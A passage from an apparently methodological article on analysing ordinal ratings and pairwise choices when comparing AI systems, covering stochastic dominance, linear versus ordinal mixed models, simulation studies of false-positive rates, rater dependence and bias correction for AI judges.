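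Bansal and colleagues also found that the format could affect which of two systems looked better. They used AI feedback to make two improved versions of a model, one from ratings and one from choices. When people compared answers with those of a reference model, the version built on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the original, and the version built on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the version built on choices and 5.0 for the one built on ratings. The test had 553 instructions, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly four points, and the reversal could be due to chance.

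More recent studies suggest that choices help most when systems are close. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, had five counsellors and four AI models sort email subject lines written by eleven language models into "Good", "Fair" and "Poor", then rank them within each category. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 73% "Good", but GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank, 3.21 against 3.46. Steigerwald and Albrecht concluded that the categories alone were enough for most decisions about which model to use. However, they had first removed the 46% of subject lines on which the assessors agreed least, which may be where ranking would have added most.

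Some of the benefit of choosing may come from seeing two outputs together. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged machine translations, including some by GPT-4, in three ways. For English to German, agreement was 0.23 when they marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they only chose the better one. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, and the two methods gave the same order for nine of the ten pairs of systems. The Supernotes participants saw both notes together when they rated them, so their ratings may already have had this benefit.

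People's choices are not very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

AI judges' choices can be consistent but biased. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the highest reliability one AI judge could reach with unlimited prompts. It was between 0.60 and 0.80 for scores on one benchmark, depending on which judges he included, and 0.99 for choices. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that assertive, wordy or flattering answers swayed AI judges' choices more than their scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges often changed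 their choice on repetition when their scores for the two answers were almost equal. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in agreement between the two formats. People may behave differently, but the order effect is a good reason to randomise the order of outputs for them too.

### What choices leave out

A choice shows which output is better, but both may be excellent or both useless. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn choices into scores, makes this clear. It gives each system a score θ, and the probability that A beats B is

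P(A beats B) = *F*(θ_A − θ_B)

where *F* is the logistic curve. Adding 3 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot fix the level. A platform that must decide whether a note is good enough to publish also needs ratings, or comparisons with a note of known quality.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of them. The experts' rankings agreed better when they came from choices (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). Zhao and colleagues put the results back on the 1-to-5 scale by using as fixed points the paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on.

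Like the sign test, choices also leave out how strong a preference is. Offering "much better" and "slightly better" as options recovers some of this information, but the analyst then has to score ordered categories again. Song and colleagues deducted two points for a much worse translation and one point for a worse one, which is a score mapping like any other.

Nor does choosing make the answers independent, because the gap between systems still varies from rater to rater and from post to post. For choices between two systems, a logistic mixed model can allow for this:

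```
choice ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)
```

The fixed intercept is the log odds that a typical rater chooses the new system on a typical item, and it is zero for an even split. Because each choice already compares the two systems, the random intercepts here correspond to random slopes in a model of ratings. The rater intercept, for instance, is that rater's leaning towards one system. De and colleagues' model of the forced choices had random intercepts for raters and items, so it allowed for variation in preferences that their model of the ratings left out. If raters can also answer "no difference", the outcome has three ordered categories, and an ordinal mixed model with the same random intercepts is suitable.

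## Does the choice of numbers change the result?

The scores an analyst gives the categories matter only if other reasonable scores would lead to a different conclusion. One system has a higher average than another under every scoring that keeps the categories in order if and only if its ratings stochastically dominate the other's. This means that its share of ratings above each cut between categories is at least as large as the other system's, and larger for at least one cut.

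### When every scoring gives the same order

To see why, recall that with three categories the difference between two averages is a weighted sum of the leads at the two cuts. The weights are the steps between neighbouring scores, so with any number of categories

A's average − B's average = Σ (size of step *k*) × (A's lead at cut *k*)

where the lead is the share of A's ratings above the cut minus the share of B's. The steps are always positive. If A never trails at any cut, no term in the sum is negative and A cannot have the lower average. If A leads at one cut and trails at another, an analyst can put either system ahead by making the right step large enough.

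Two invented systems show how little this can take.

| System | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Helpful | At least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 70% |

A's share of ratings above the lower cut is 20 percentage points higher than B's, but its share above the upper cut is 25 points lower. With a middle score of *m*, A's average minus B's is 0.20*m* − 0.25(1 − *m*), which is zero when *m* is about 0.56. The next table adds t-tests for a study with 100 independent ratings of each system.

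| Score for "somewhat helpful" | A's average | B's average | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

From the same 200 ratings, one analyst could report that B is significantly better and another that A is. A is dependable but rarely impressive, while B is often excellent and often useless, so which is better depends on how much a middling answer is worth. The rank-sum test shows no significant difference between them (p = 0.54).

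The rule also applies to paired designs, because each system's average depends only on its own ratings. The 24 readers' ratings, which reversed the result of the signed-rank test, are an extreme case of the same crossing.

De and colleagues published averages for the Supernotes study rather than the share of each answer, but we can estimate the shares. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the share of "somewhat helpful" ratings equals 4 × (mean − mean² − variance). With the standard deviations inferred earlier from the confidence intervals (about 0.38 and 0.45), the estimated share for the Supernotes is 4 × (0.755 − 0.570 − 0.143) = 0.17.

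| Notes | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernotes | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| Best existing notes | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The Supernotes lead by about 17 points at both cuts, so their average would be about 0.17 higher whatever score the middle rating gets. If the published intervals were 30% wider than the usual formula gives, to allow for repeated raters, the leads would be about 12 and 22 points, and the Supernotes would still dominate. The result of this study therefore doesn't depend on Community Notes' choice of 0.5 for the middle rating.

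### Testing for dominance first

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that analysts should check for dominance before comparing averages or ranks. In their view, the long dispute over t-tests and rank tests misses the main problem, because both tests reduce each set of ratings to its overall level. In an invented example, 40% of Marines are never sad and 30% are always sad, while most students are in between. Both tests would indicate that students are sadder, even though a larger share of Marines than students are always sad.

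They compare four models of how two groups' ratings differ:

- In the null model, the two groups have the same probabilities for every category.
- In the shift model, a single shift of a normal curve accounts for the whole difference, as in basic probit regression.
- In the dominance model, one group is at least as high at every cut, but its lead can vary freely.
- In the unconstrained model, the groups can differ in any way, so their ratings can cross.

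A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicted the data than another. To compare the dominance model with the unconstrained model, the analyst calculates the probability of dominance under the unconstrained model before and after seeing the data, then divides the second probability by the first. If the probability rises from 20% to 90%, the Bayes factor is 4.5 in favour of dominance. With a starting probability of 20%, the Bayes factor can't exceed 5, because the final probability can't exceed 100%.

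Schnuerch and colleagues apply this to a March 2020 survey in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how Donald Trump and their state officials were handling the Covid-19 pandemic.

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32% | 19% | 25% | 24% |
| State officials | 8% | 22% | 49% | 21% |

The comparison strongly favoured the unconstrained model because Trump received more of both extreme ratings than state officials did. Splitting the sample by party explained the crossing, since at every cut Republicans rated Trump higher and Democrats rated state officials higher. A divisive note on a social network could produce the same pattern, so it makes sense to look at groups of raters separately when ratings cross.

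State officials led Trump by 24 and 21 points at the two lower cuts and trailed by only 3 at the top one. For Trump to have the higher average, the step from "good" to "excellent" would have to be worth about 15 times as much as each of the other steps. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that it makes little sense to discuss whether people thought Trump had done better or worse than state officials. With more than 11,000 answers, a test can give very strong evidence that ratings cross even when the crossing is too small to matter. It is more useful to know how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse the order, which is about 15 to 1 for the survey but only 1.25 to 1 for systems A and B.

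In small studies, the opposite danger is that a crossing appears by chance. If two systems are truly equal at one cut, the otherwise weaker system will come out slightly ahead there about half the time, so a small observed crossing is weak evidence of a real one. The method also assumes two independent groups of raters, so it would need extending for a study like the Supernotes experiment, where the same readers rate both systems.

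### Average ratings and average impressions

Dominance compares the ratings themselves, whereas Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, focus on the impressions behind the ratings, which ordinal regression treats as a latent variable. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated the categories as numbers with known distances between them. They show that this can lead researchers to find a difference where none exists, miss a real one or get its direction wrong.

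All three can happen when impressions of one system vary more than those of the other. In the table below, the thresholds are −1 and 0 for every system, and impressions are normally distributed.

| System | Average impression | Standard deviation | Not / somewhat / helpful | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 1 | 7% / 24% / 69% | 0.81 |
| New, version 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 23% / 17% / 60% | 0.69 |
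| New, version 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 18% / 16% / 66% | 0.74 |
| New, version 3 | 1.3 | 2 | 13% / 13% / 74% | 0.81 |

Version 1 makes the same average impression as the old system but has a lower average score, which is a false alarm. Version 2 makes a better average impression but also has a lower average score, which is a reversal. Version 3 makes a much better average impression but has the same average score, which is a miss. These errors occur because a brilliant note can be rated no higher than "helpful", so it cannot make up for a useless one. On a scale where most ratings are near the bottom, extra variation would raise the average score instead.

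Liddell and Kruschke also found reversals in real data. For one pair of films, a t-test on the star ratings and a probit model strongly supported opposite conclusions. They report that averaging several items does not solve the problem and that there is no sure way to detect it by analysing the numeric scores. They recommend probit models instead.

Whether version 2's lower score is an error depends on whether the analyst wants to compare the ratings or the impressions behind them. The old system gets more ratings of at least "somewhat helpful" (93% against 82%) and more "helpful" ratings (69% against 66%), so it has the higher average under any scores that increase with helpfulness. Version 2 has the better average impression only because its curve extends further above the upper threshold, where every impression receives the same rating. Readers didn't report how far above the threshold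 their impressions were. The model's estimate of that distance depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which can't be tested with three-category ratings.

A platform that wants to know how often readers will find a note useful should prefer the old system. A psychologist who wants to measure the impressions themselves has more reason to follow Liddell and Kruschke, but needs better evidence about the top of the scale. More categories and forced choices between outputs that both get the top rating would help.

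### The same dispute over happiness

Economists have debated this in research on happiness, where surveys often ask whether people are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that ordinal regression does not solve the problem, because the latent scale it assumes has no natural spacing either. Stretching that scale changes the averages without changing who is happier than whom.

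If an impression *X* follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of *e*^*X* is *e*^(μ + σ²/2). This stretches the upper end of the line and rewards variation. The average of −*e*^(−*X*) is −*e*^(−μ + σ²/2), which stretches the lower end and penalises it. Applied to the old system and version 2, they give:

| Latent scale | Old system | New, version 2 | Higher average |
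|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 0.5 | 0.8 | new |
| *e*^*X* | 2.7 | 16.4 | new |
| −*e*^(−*X*) | −1.0 | −3.3 | old |

Whenever two normal curves have different spreads, some stretching of this kind reverses the order of their averages. Bond and Lang reported that they could reverse standard findings in nine areas of happiness research.

Stretching the line never changes which of two medians is higher, so one response is to compare medians. Version 2 has the higher median impression on all three scales. But more than half of each system's ratings are "helpful", so both medians lie above the upper threshold, and their order again depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Comparing medians is more useful when they fall in different categories.

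Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, who also study happiness, replied that many reversals require people to use the answer scale in implausibly uneven ways. Whether such reversals are a realistic concern is therefore an empirical question, which depends on how uneven the steps on real scales are.

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI-assisted medical diagnosis, used an ordinal model to estimate the eight thresholds of a nine-category scale. The seven categories between them were widest towards the ends, at 1.53 and 1.41 units, and narrowest in the middle, at 0.96. The widest was about 1.6 times the narrowest. These widths depend on the model's assumed curve, and another question could have a different pattern. Still, unevenness of that size could easily reverse the order of systems A and B, though it is far smaller than the 15-to-1 ratio in the Covid survey.

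Another approach is to estimate the spacing between the rating points and use it to set the scores. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), a study of beauty filters and first impressions, did this for seven-point ratings and used the new scores in linear mixed models. It calls the result the "true spacing" between the points, although this too depends on the chosen model. The study also chose its models partly by the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which improve with a closer fit and worsen with extra parameters. Shrinking all the scores improves both criteria for a linear model, so comparisons between scorings need a correction for this.

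### Studies that analysed the same ratings both ways

Several recent studies of AI systems fitted both linear and ordinal models to the same ratings, and their results give some idea of how often the choice matters.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compared labels from an automated pipeline with human-written labels and found that the pipeline did better in both analyses. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, 216 viewers watched a total of 4,832 clips and rated the captions, which came from television broadcasts or automatic speech recognition, with or without a delay. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts and four AI models rate 18 simulated counselling sessions, in which three differently configured AI counsellors talked to AI clients. The table gives some of their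 results.

| Study | Question | Linear model | Ordinal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | Did the pipeline's labels get higher ratings? | +0.47 points (0.28 to 0.65) | odds ratio 2.38 (1.23 to 4.01) |
| *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* | Did delay affect quality ratings? | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* | Did the extra harm from delay on TV captions vary with viewers' hearing? | p = 0.056 | p = 0.018 |
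| Kiuchi and colleagues | Did the gaps between AI and expert ratings of empathy vary between counsellors? | p = 0.115 | p = 0.012 |

In the study of labels, the linear and ordinal estimates have the same direction, but the evidence from the linear model is stronger. Its estimate is about five standard errors from zero, while the ordinal estimate, on the log scale, is about three. The choice of scores may not be the reason, because the ordinal model had random effects for raters, concepts, rating contexts and individual labels. A linear model with fewer of these would make the result look more certain whatever scores it used.

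The two results that changed from non-significant to significant are both interactions, which measure whether one difference is larger than another. Dominance doesn't prevent an interaction from changing with the scoring. Suppose one group's ratings rise from 2 to 4 and another group's from 4 to 6. Both groups improve under any scoring. With equal steps they improve by the same amount, so there is no interaction, but if the step from 5 to 6 is worth more than the others, the second group improves more. Liddell and Kruschke likewise found false alarms, misses and reversals for interactions.

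The caption and counselling studies provide 23 comparisons between linear and ordinal tests. Switching from one to the other changed whether the result was significant at the 0.05 level in two of the 11 tests of an interaction and none of the 12 tests of a simple effect. This is only a rough guide, because many of the tests share the same ratings, but it fits the theory. The choice of scores is less likely to change a conclusion about which system is better than a conclusion about whether that system's lead is larger for experts than for beginners.

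When the linear and ordinal models disagree, the ordinal result is not necessarily right. GPT-5.5 gave the two counsellors with structured prompts a 4 for empathy in all 36 of its ratings, while the experts' ratings had standard deviations above 0.9. Both the linear model and the basic ordinal model assume that the raters' answers vary equally, which is false here, so neither p-value for the empathy interaction is reliable.

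Another of Kiuchi and colleagues' results depended more on how the analysis treated raters than on how it treated the rating categories. The experts rated how well each counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing. In the linear model, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.33 points lower with minimal instructions than with a structured prompt, which was just short of significance (p = 0.051). The difference was significant in the ordinal model. But an analysis of the differences within each expert's ratings, which allowed experts to vary in how much they preferred one counsellor over the other, reduced the gap to 0.24 points, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.73.

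Other studies report that the two kinds of model agreed. The agreement in *Label Over Logic?* is unsurprising because the gap in ratings was large. Its 505 participants rated the logic of fallacious comments about 3.4 out of 5 when told that a person had written them, alone or with AI help, and between 2.4 and 2.6 in the other conditions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), which reports two experiments on people creating things together with AI, also found that ordinal mixed models supported its main conclusions.

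*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) is the study closest to a three-category helpfulness question. It had people rate the quality of written patient cases from 1 to 3. It relied on linear mixed models because ordinal regression was unstable, with many ratings at the ends of the scale. The ordinal model gave similar contrasts but "inflated standard errors". "Inflated" is the right word only if the linear standard errors were correct. When nearly everyone chooses the same category, the data may contain little information about the size of a difference, and a wide interval may reflect that uncertainty more accurately. The standard errors are also in different units, points for the linear model and log odds for the ordinal one, so they can only be compared relative to the estimates.

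This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies would suggest. Most of these teams ran the ordinal model as a check on a linear result, and a team that finds the two in conflict may change its main analysis instead of reporting the conflict. Many of the effects were also large. Delay reduced the average quality rating of TV captions from 5.09 to 3.66 out of 7, a drop that almost any method would detect. The studies therefore show that the choice often makes no difference to large, simple effects, but they can't show how often it matters when two systems are nearly equal in quality.

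Linear and ordinal models can also agree because they miss the same differences. With 100 ratings each of systems A and B, a t-test on equally spaced scores gives p = 0.59, and ordinal regression with a single shift gives p ≈ 0.5. An analyst who ran both would report a robust finding of no significant difference and miss the large differences at both cuts.

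## Which methods give false positives or miss real differences?

Two statistical models fitted to the same ratings may disagree, and researchers can't tell from real data which is right because they don't know the true difference between the systems. In a simulation, they set this difference to zero or another chosen amount, generate thousands of artificial studies, and count how often each test gives a significant result.

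The results of a simulation depend on how it generates the ratings. Cutting a normal curve at fixed thresholds produces data that suit an ordinal model, while scoring the categories in equal steps removes the main objection to a t-test. The estimates also become more precise with more runs. With 10,000 simulated studies, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. With 100 studies, an estimated power of 50% has a margin of about 10 points.

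### Unpaired ratings

de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, compared the t-test with the rank-sum test. They defined 14 distributions over five categories, from near-unanimity to an even split between the two extremes, and drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination.

When both samples came from the same distribution, both tests had false-positive rates close to 5% in nearly every case. The exceptions involved a distribution in which 90% of people chose the top category. Both rates were below 1% with ten ratings per group, and between 7% and 8% with 5 ratings in one group and 20 in the other. These results support the claim that t-tests tolerate lumpy, skewed data. They don't test the interval assumption, because two systems with identical distributions have equal averages under any scoring.

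The tests also had similar power for most pairs of distributions. The large differences in power involved polarised ratings. The next table compares two polarised distributions with a moderate one that has an average of 3.54. In the moderate distribution, 1%, 4%, 50%, 30% and 15% of people chose the five categories, from lowest to highest. Each group has 200 ratings.

| Polarised distribution | Average | Chance of beating a moderate rating (ties count half) | Missed by t-test | Missed by rank-sum test |
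|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% | 3.70 | 59% | 71% | 9% |
| 45%, 5%, 0%, 5%, 45% | 3.00 | 46% | 5% | 62% |

In the top row, the averages are close, but a polarised rating is usually higher than a moderate one. In the bottom row, the averages are far apart, but each kind of rating is higher nearly equally often. De Winter and Dodou counted any detected difference between distributions as a success, so a "miss" here often means that the test is sensitive to a different kind of difference. Both polarised distributions cross the moderate one, and which test has more power depends on how they cross.

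The simulations leave out a realistic case where two systems have equal average ratings but one system's ratings vary more. De Winter and Dodou cite earlier work showing that false-positive rates can then be far from 5% if the groups also differ in size.

### Paired ratings in small studies

For paired designs, Derrick and White varied the number of pairs from 10 to 50 and the correlation between the two ratings from 0 to 0.75, with 10,000 runs per condition. The tests differed most when ratings were skewed and strongly correlated. In the table below, two thirds of ratings are in the top category, the correlation is 0.75 and the systems are equally good.

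| Pairs | Signed-rank, zeros dropped | Signed-rank, Pratt's version | Paired t-test | Rank-sum test, ignoring the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5% |

A test with a false-positive rate below 5% usually has lower power. When ratings were less skewed and the systems differed by about half a standard deviation, the standard signed-rank test had 30% power with ten pairs, compared with 40% for the t-test and 42% for Pratt's version. With 20 pairs, the figures were 71%, 75% and 74%, and with 30 pairs all three were about 90%. The rank-sum test, which ignores the pairing, reached only 43% with 30 pairs.

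The standard test rejects so rarely with ten pairs because it drops ties. In the skewed condition, about two thirds of pairs are ties, which leaves an average of three or four differences, and an exact test needs at least six to reject.

The apparent improvement with Pratt's version, a false-positive rate of 4%, probably comes from the normal approximation. An exact version of Pratt's test also needs at least six non-zero differences to reach significance, because ranking the zeros doesn't add any positive or negative signs. Only about 8% of these ten-pair studies would have that many, so the exact false-positive rate would be below 0.5%.

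When four differences are non-zero and all go in the same direction, Pratt's version with the normal approximation gives p = 0.046 or 0.047, even though four differences would all agree by chance one time in eight. Counting such samples as significant gives an expected false-positive rate of about 4%, as in the table. The half-unit correction would raise these p-values to just above 0.05. Pratt's higher power with ten pairs may therefore come partly from counting results as significant on too little evidence.

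Meek, Ozgur and Dunning (2007) made a stronger case for the t-test in *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data*. They simulated 27,850 samples of 5, 10 or 15 ratings and tested each sample against a fixed value, much as a paired test compares differences with zero. These are their results for five-point ratings and samples of ten, averaged over differences in both directions.

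| Test | Significance level | False positives | Missed, difference of 0.5 | Missed, difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.05 | 4.1% | 73% | 18% |
| signed-rank | 0.05 | 1.9% | 81% | 31% |
| signed-rank | 0.10 | 5.1% | 67% | 13% |

Meek and colleagues compared the tests at the same significance level and found that the t-test missed fewer differences. They concluded that, under such conditions, the only reason to use the signed-rank test is to know the exact false-positive rate. But at a level of 0.05, the signed-rank test gave less than half as many false positives as the t-test. If only the signed-rank test's level is raised to 0.10, the two tests have similar false-positive rates, and the signed-rank test misses slightly fewer differences. The t-test therefore missed fewer differences at 0.05 mostly because its false-positive rate was closer to the permitted 5%.

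That is still a practical advantage for someone who must use the 0.05 level. With five ratings, the t-test detected 41% of full-point differences, while the signed-rank test could detect none.

The conditions in both sets of simulations favoured the t-test. Derrick and White shifted a normal curve without changing its spread, and Meek and colleagues drew ratings from binomial distributions, which are often close to bell-shaped. Neither set included a case like the 24 readers, whose signed-rank result reversed when the middle score changed, so neither resolves the objection about unequal steps between ratings.

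By contrast, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a more recent simulation study, recommends the signed-rank test for p-values from paired numeric scores, and the sign test for anyone who wants to be more cautious. It tested methods for AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items, including scores from 1 to 5. In the simulations, bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in most settings with fewer than 100 items. With 20 or more independent pairs and no crossing, the choice between a t-test and a signed-rank test seems to matter little.

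### Linear and ordinal mixed models

Many rating studies are too small for any test to work well. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons of rated systems in 41 papers from a 2019 language-processing conference. About 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item.

They then estimated how much raters and items vary in several large datasets and simulated new studies with similar variation. In the high-variance setting, typical of most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Supernotes' lead was 0.17. Even in the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

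Low power also makes significant results misleading. In one of their examples, 65% of people prefer system B. A study with 25 people has about 30% power, and its result is significant in B's favour only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose B. Every significant result in B's favour therefore exaggerates B's lead.

Howcroft and Rieser objected that these simulations generated numeric scores instead of ordered categories and had every rater judge every item. They fitted ordinal mixed models to real ratings, mostly on six-point scales, and used the estimates to simulate studies in which each person rated 25 items. Each simulated study had 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They analysed the simulated data with linear and ordinal mixed models, both with random slopes.

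Howcroft and Rieser found that the ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every condition they tested, especially with small differences, small samples and high variance. With 50 items, the ordinal model had about as much power as the linear model with 100. They conclude that an ordinal model "will always lead to more reliable results".

The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. The data were simulated from the same kind of ordinal model that performed best in the comparison. There were only 100 simulated studies per condition, so the individual power estimates are imprecise, though chance is unlikely to explain their consistent direction. Every simulation included a real difference, so the paper reports no false-positive rates. These rates matter because a test that gives significant results too easily also appears powerful.

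The size of the advantage is surprising too. If the linear model needs twice as many items, it is in effect wasting half the sample. For independent ratings and a small shift that satisfies proportional odds, the calculated loss from using equal-step scores is less than 1% of the sample when 25% of ratings are "not helpful", 35% "somewhat helpful" and 40% "helpful". On a six-point scale with 50%, 30%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% of ratings in each category, from the top down, the loss is still only about 17%.

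Some of the remaining gap may arise because the ordinal model's p-values use a normal approximation. Unlike the linear analysis, this approximation doesn't account for the number of raters. The smallest design has 300 ratings (two systems, 50 items and three ratings per text), with 12 raters giving 25 ratings each. If most of the uncertainty came from differences between those raters, a normal approximation would give a false-positive rate of 7% or 8%, which is too small an error to explain the whole gap. A simulation with two equally good systems would show whether the ordinal model's extra power is real.

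*Item response models for the longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life* (2016), however, cites earlier simulations in which linear mixed models had at least as much power as ordinal ones. But those linear models used sums of several questionnaire items, which suit a linear model better than a single rating does.

The choice of model also affects estimates of how similar one person's ratings are. *Estimating intracluster correlation for ordinal data* (2022) tested how well models estimate the correlation between the continuous values underlying observations from the same group. Linear mixed models underestimated this correlation, while ordinal mixed models were almost unbiased. The correlation between the ratings themselves is lower because cutting continuous values into categories adds rounding noise, so the result does not show that a linear model gives the wrong standard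 error for a difference in average ratings.

### Several ratings from each person

Steen and Markert studied what happens when an analysis ignores who gave each rating. They fitted an ordinal mixed model to their own seven-point ratings of summaries, then set the average differences between systems to zero. In the modified model, individual raters still preferred particular systems, and systems still did better on some documents than others, but these differences averaged out across the population.

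Steen and Markert varied the number of raters and simulated 2,000 studies for each design. Each study had 100 documents and three judgements of every summary.

| Raters | Documents per rater | False positives at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | about 40% |
| 60 | 5 | about 8% |
| 300 | 1 | about 5%, after averaging the three judgements of each summary |

A false-positive rate of 40% implies that the true standard error is about 2.3 times the one the test uses. For comparing systems, the 300 judgements from three raters provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. With 60 raters, the true standard error is about 1.1 times the one the test uses.

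A randomisation test gave almost the same false-positive rates as the t-test. This test randomly swaps the two systems' labels within each pair and recalculates the difference, thousands of times, to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. It assumes that each pair can be swapped independently of the others, but doesn't assume a normal distribution.

Suppose Ann slightly prefers system A on all 100 documents. Her preference shifts all 100 differences in the same direction, but swapping the two systems' scores independently on each document reverses about half of those shifts, so they nearly cancel. The average difference therefore varies much less across shuffles than it would across real studies with new raters. Switching to the signed-rank test does not help, because it also treats the signs of the differences as independent.

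A valid randomisation test would swap all of a rater's labels together. With three raters, there are only 2³ = 8 swap patterns, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, so the test cannot give a significant result however many documents they judge. A mixed model can give one, but only by assuming that the differences between raters follow a particular distribution.

Averaging ratings until the averages are independent also solves the problem. In Steen and Markert's experiment, a separate group of three people judged each block of five documents, so the averages of the 20 blocks are independent and an ordinary test can compare them. This would not work if online workers could judge as many documents as they liked, because their work would overlap irregularly.

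### More raters or more ratings per item

Steen and Markert also simulated real differences between systems. With 100 documents and three judgements per summary, the power to detect these differences dropped sharply when only a few people did all the judging. A test on block averages lost even more power than a mixed model, because fewer raters meant fewer blocks.

For a fixed number of judgements, having each person judge different documents always gave more power than having several people judge the same ones. The variance formula for paired designs explains why. Suppose 60 raters each compare two systems on five posts, with the standard deviations invented for the Supernotes example. If three people judge each post, the study covers 100 posts and the standard error is 0.041. Giving every rater different posts increases the coverage to 300 posts and lowers the standard error to 0.035, which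 raises the power to detect a difference of 0.10 from 68% to 80%.

Other researchers recommend more ratings per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to represent human judgements and the outputs of two AI models. One model matched the human judgements, and the other had 30% of its answers altered at random. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the safety of all 350 conversations.

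With a budget of 5,000 ratings, comparing the two models' accuracy gave p = 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and p = 0.045 when it kept the same raters across conversations. In another dataset, a separate group of people rated each batch of 20 social media comments. Keeping those groups together increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Both results are consistent with Steen and Markert's conclusion that ignoring raters makes evidence look stronger than it is.

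Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset creators consider using more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly found that collecting more ratings on fewer items can make results more reproducible.

This advice conflicts less with Steen and Markert's than it seems to. Several of the measures in Pandita and colleagues' study compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers to each item, which requires more than one rating per item. A comparison of average helpfulness doesn't require that spread. Also, when every rater judges every item, the number of raters can't increase unless the number of ratings per item does too. Steen and Markert varied the two separately, so their results are more relevant to comparing two systems' average ratings.

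### Ratings from AI judges

A study that uses a single AI judge has only one rater. If the judge rates longer answers higher and one system writes longer answers, the same bias affects every item, so adding items makes a false positive more likely.

Suppose two systems are equally good, but on a five-point scale a judge scores one of them 0.1 points higher on average. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1, a test gives a significant result about 14% of the time with 80 items and about 89% of the time with 1,000.

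In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false positives were most common when the AI judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures. The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. Researchers often justify using an AI judge by showing that it agrees well with people, and they often call agreement between 0.80 and 0.90 "almost perfect".

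High agreement between the judge and human raters can increase the risk of a false positive, because it usually means the judge's scores contain less random noise. In the 80-item example, halving the standard deviation to 0.5 while keeping the bias at 0.1 raises the false-positive rate from 14% to 43%. A small bias towards one system barely affects agreement measures, which mostly reflect whether the judge and the human raters separate good answers from bad ones.

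Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human ratings of a random sample of items to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

corrected difference = judge's difference on all items + (human difference − judge's difference on the sample)

Suppose a judge puts system A ahead by 0.30 points over 500 items. On 50 randomly chosen items, the judge puts A ahead by 0.28 and human raters by 0.10. The corrected lead is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.28 = 0.12.

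Arawjo applied a refined version of this correction to nine common tests, including the signed-rank test. The tests' false-positive rates stayed close to 5% across a wide range of simulated biases, as long as the human-rated items were a random sample. The judge's scores add only a moderate amount of information. If their squared correlation with the human ratings is 0.4, 50 human-rated items plus 450 rated only by the judge are about as informative as 78 human-rated items. The correction treats the human ratings as the standard, so if only three people supply the ratings, any preferences they share remain in the result.

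### Comparing the two problems

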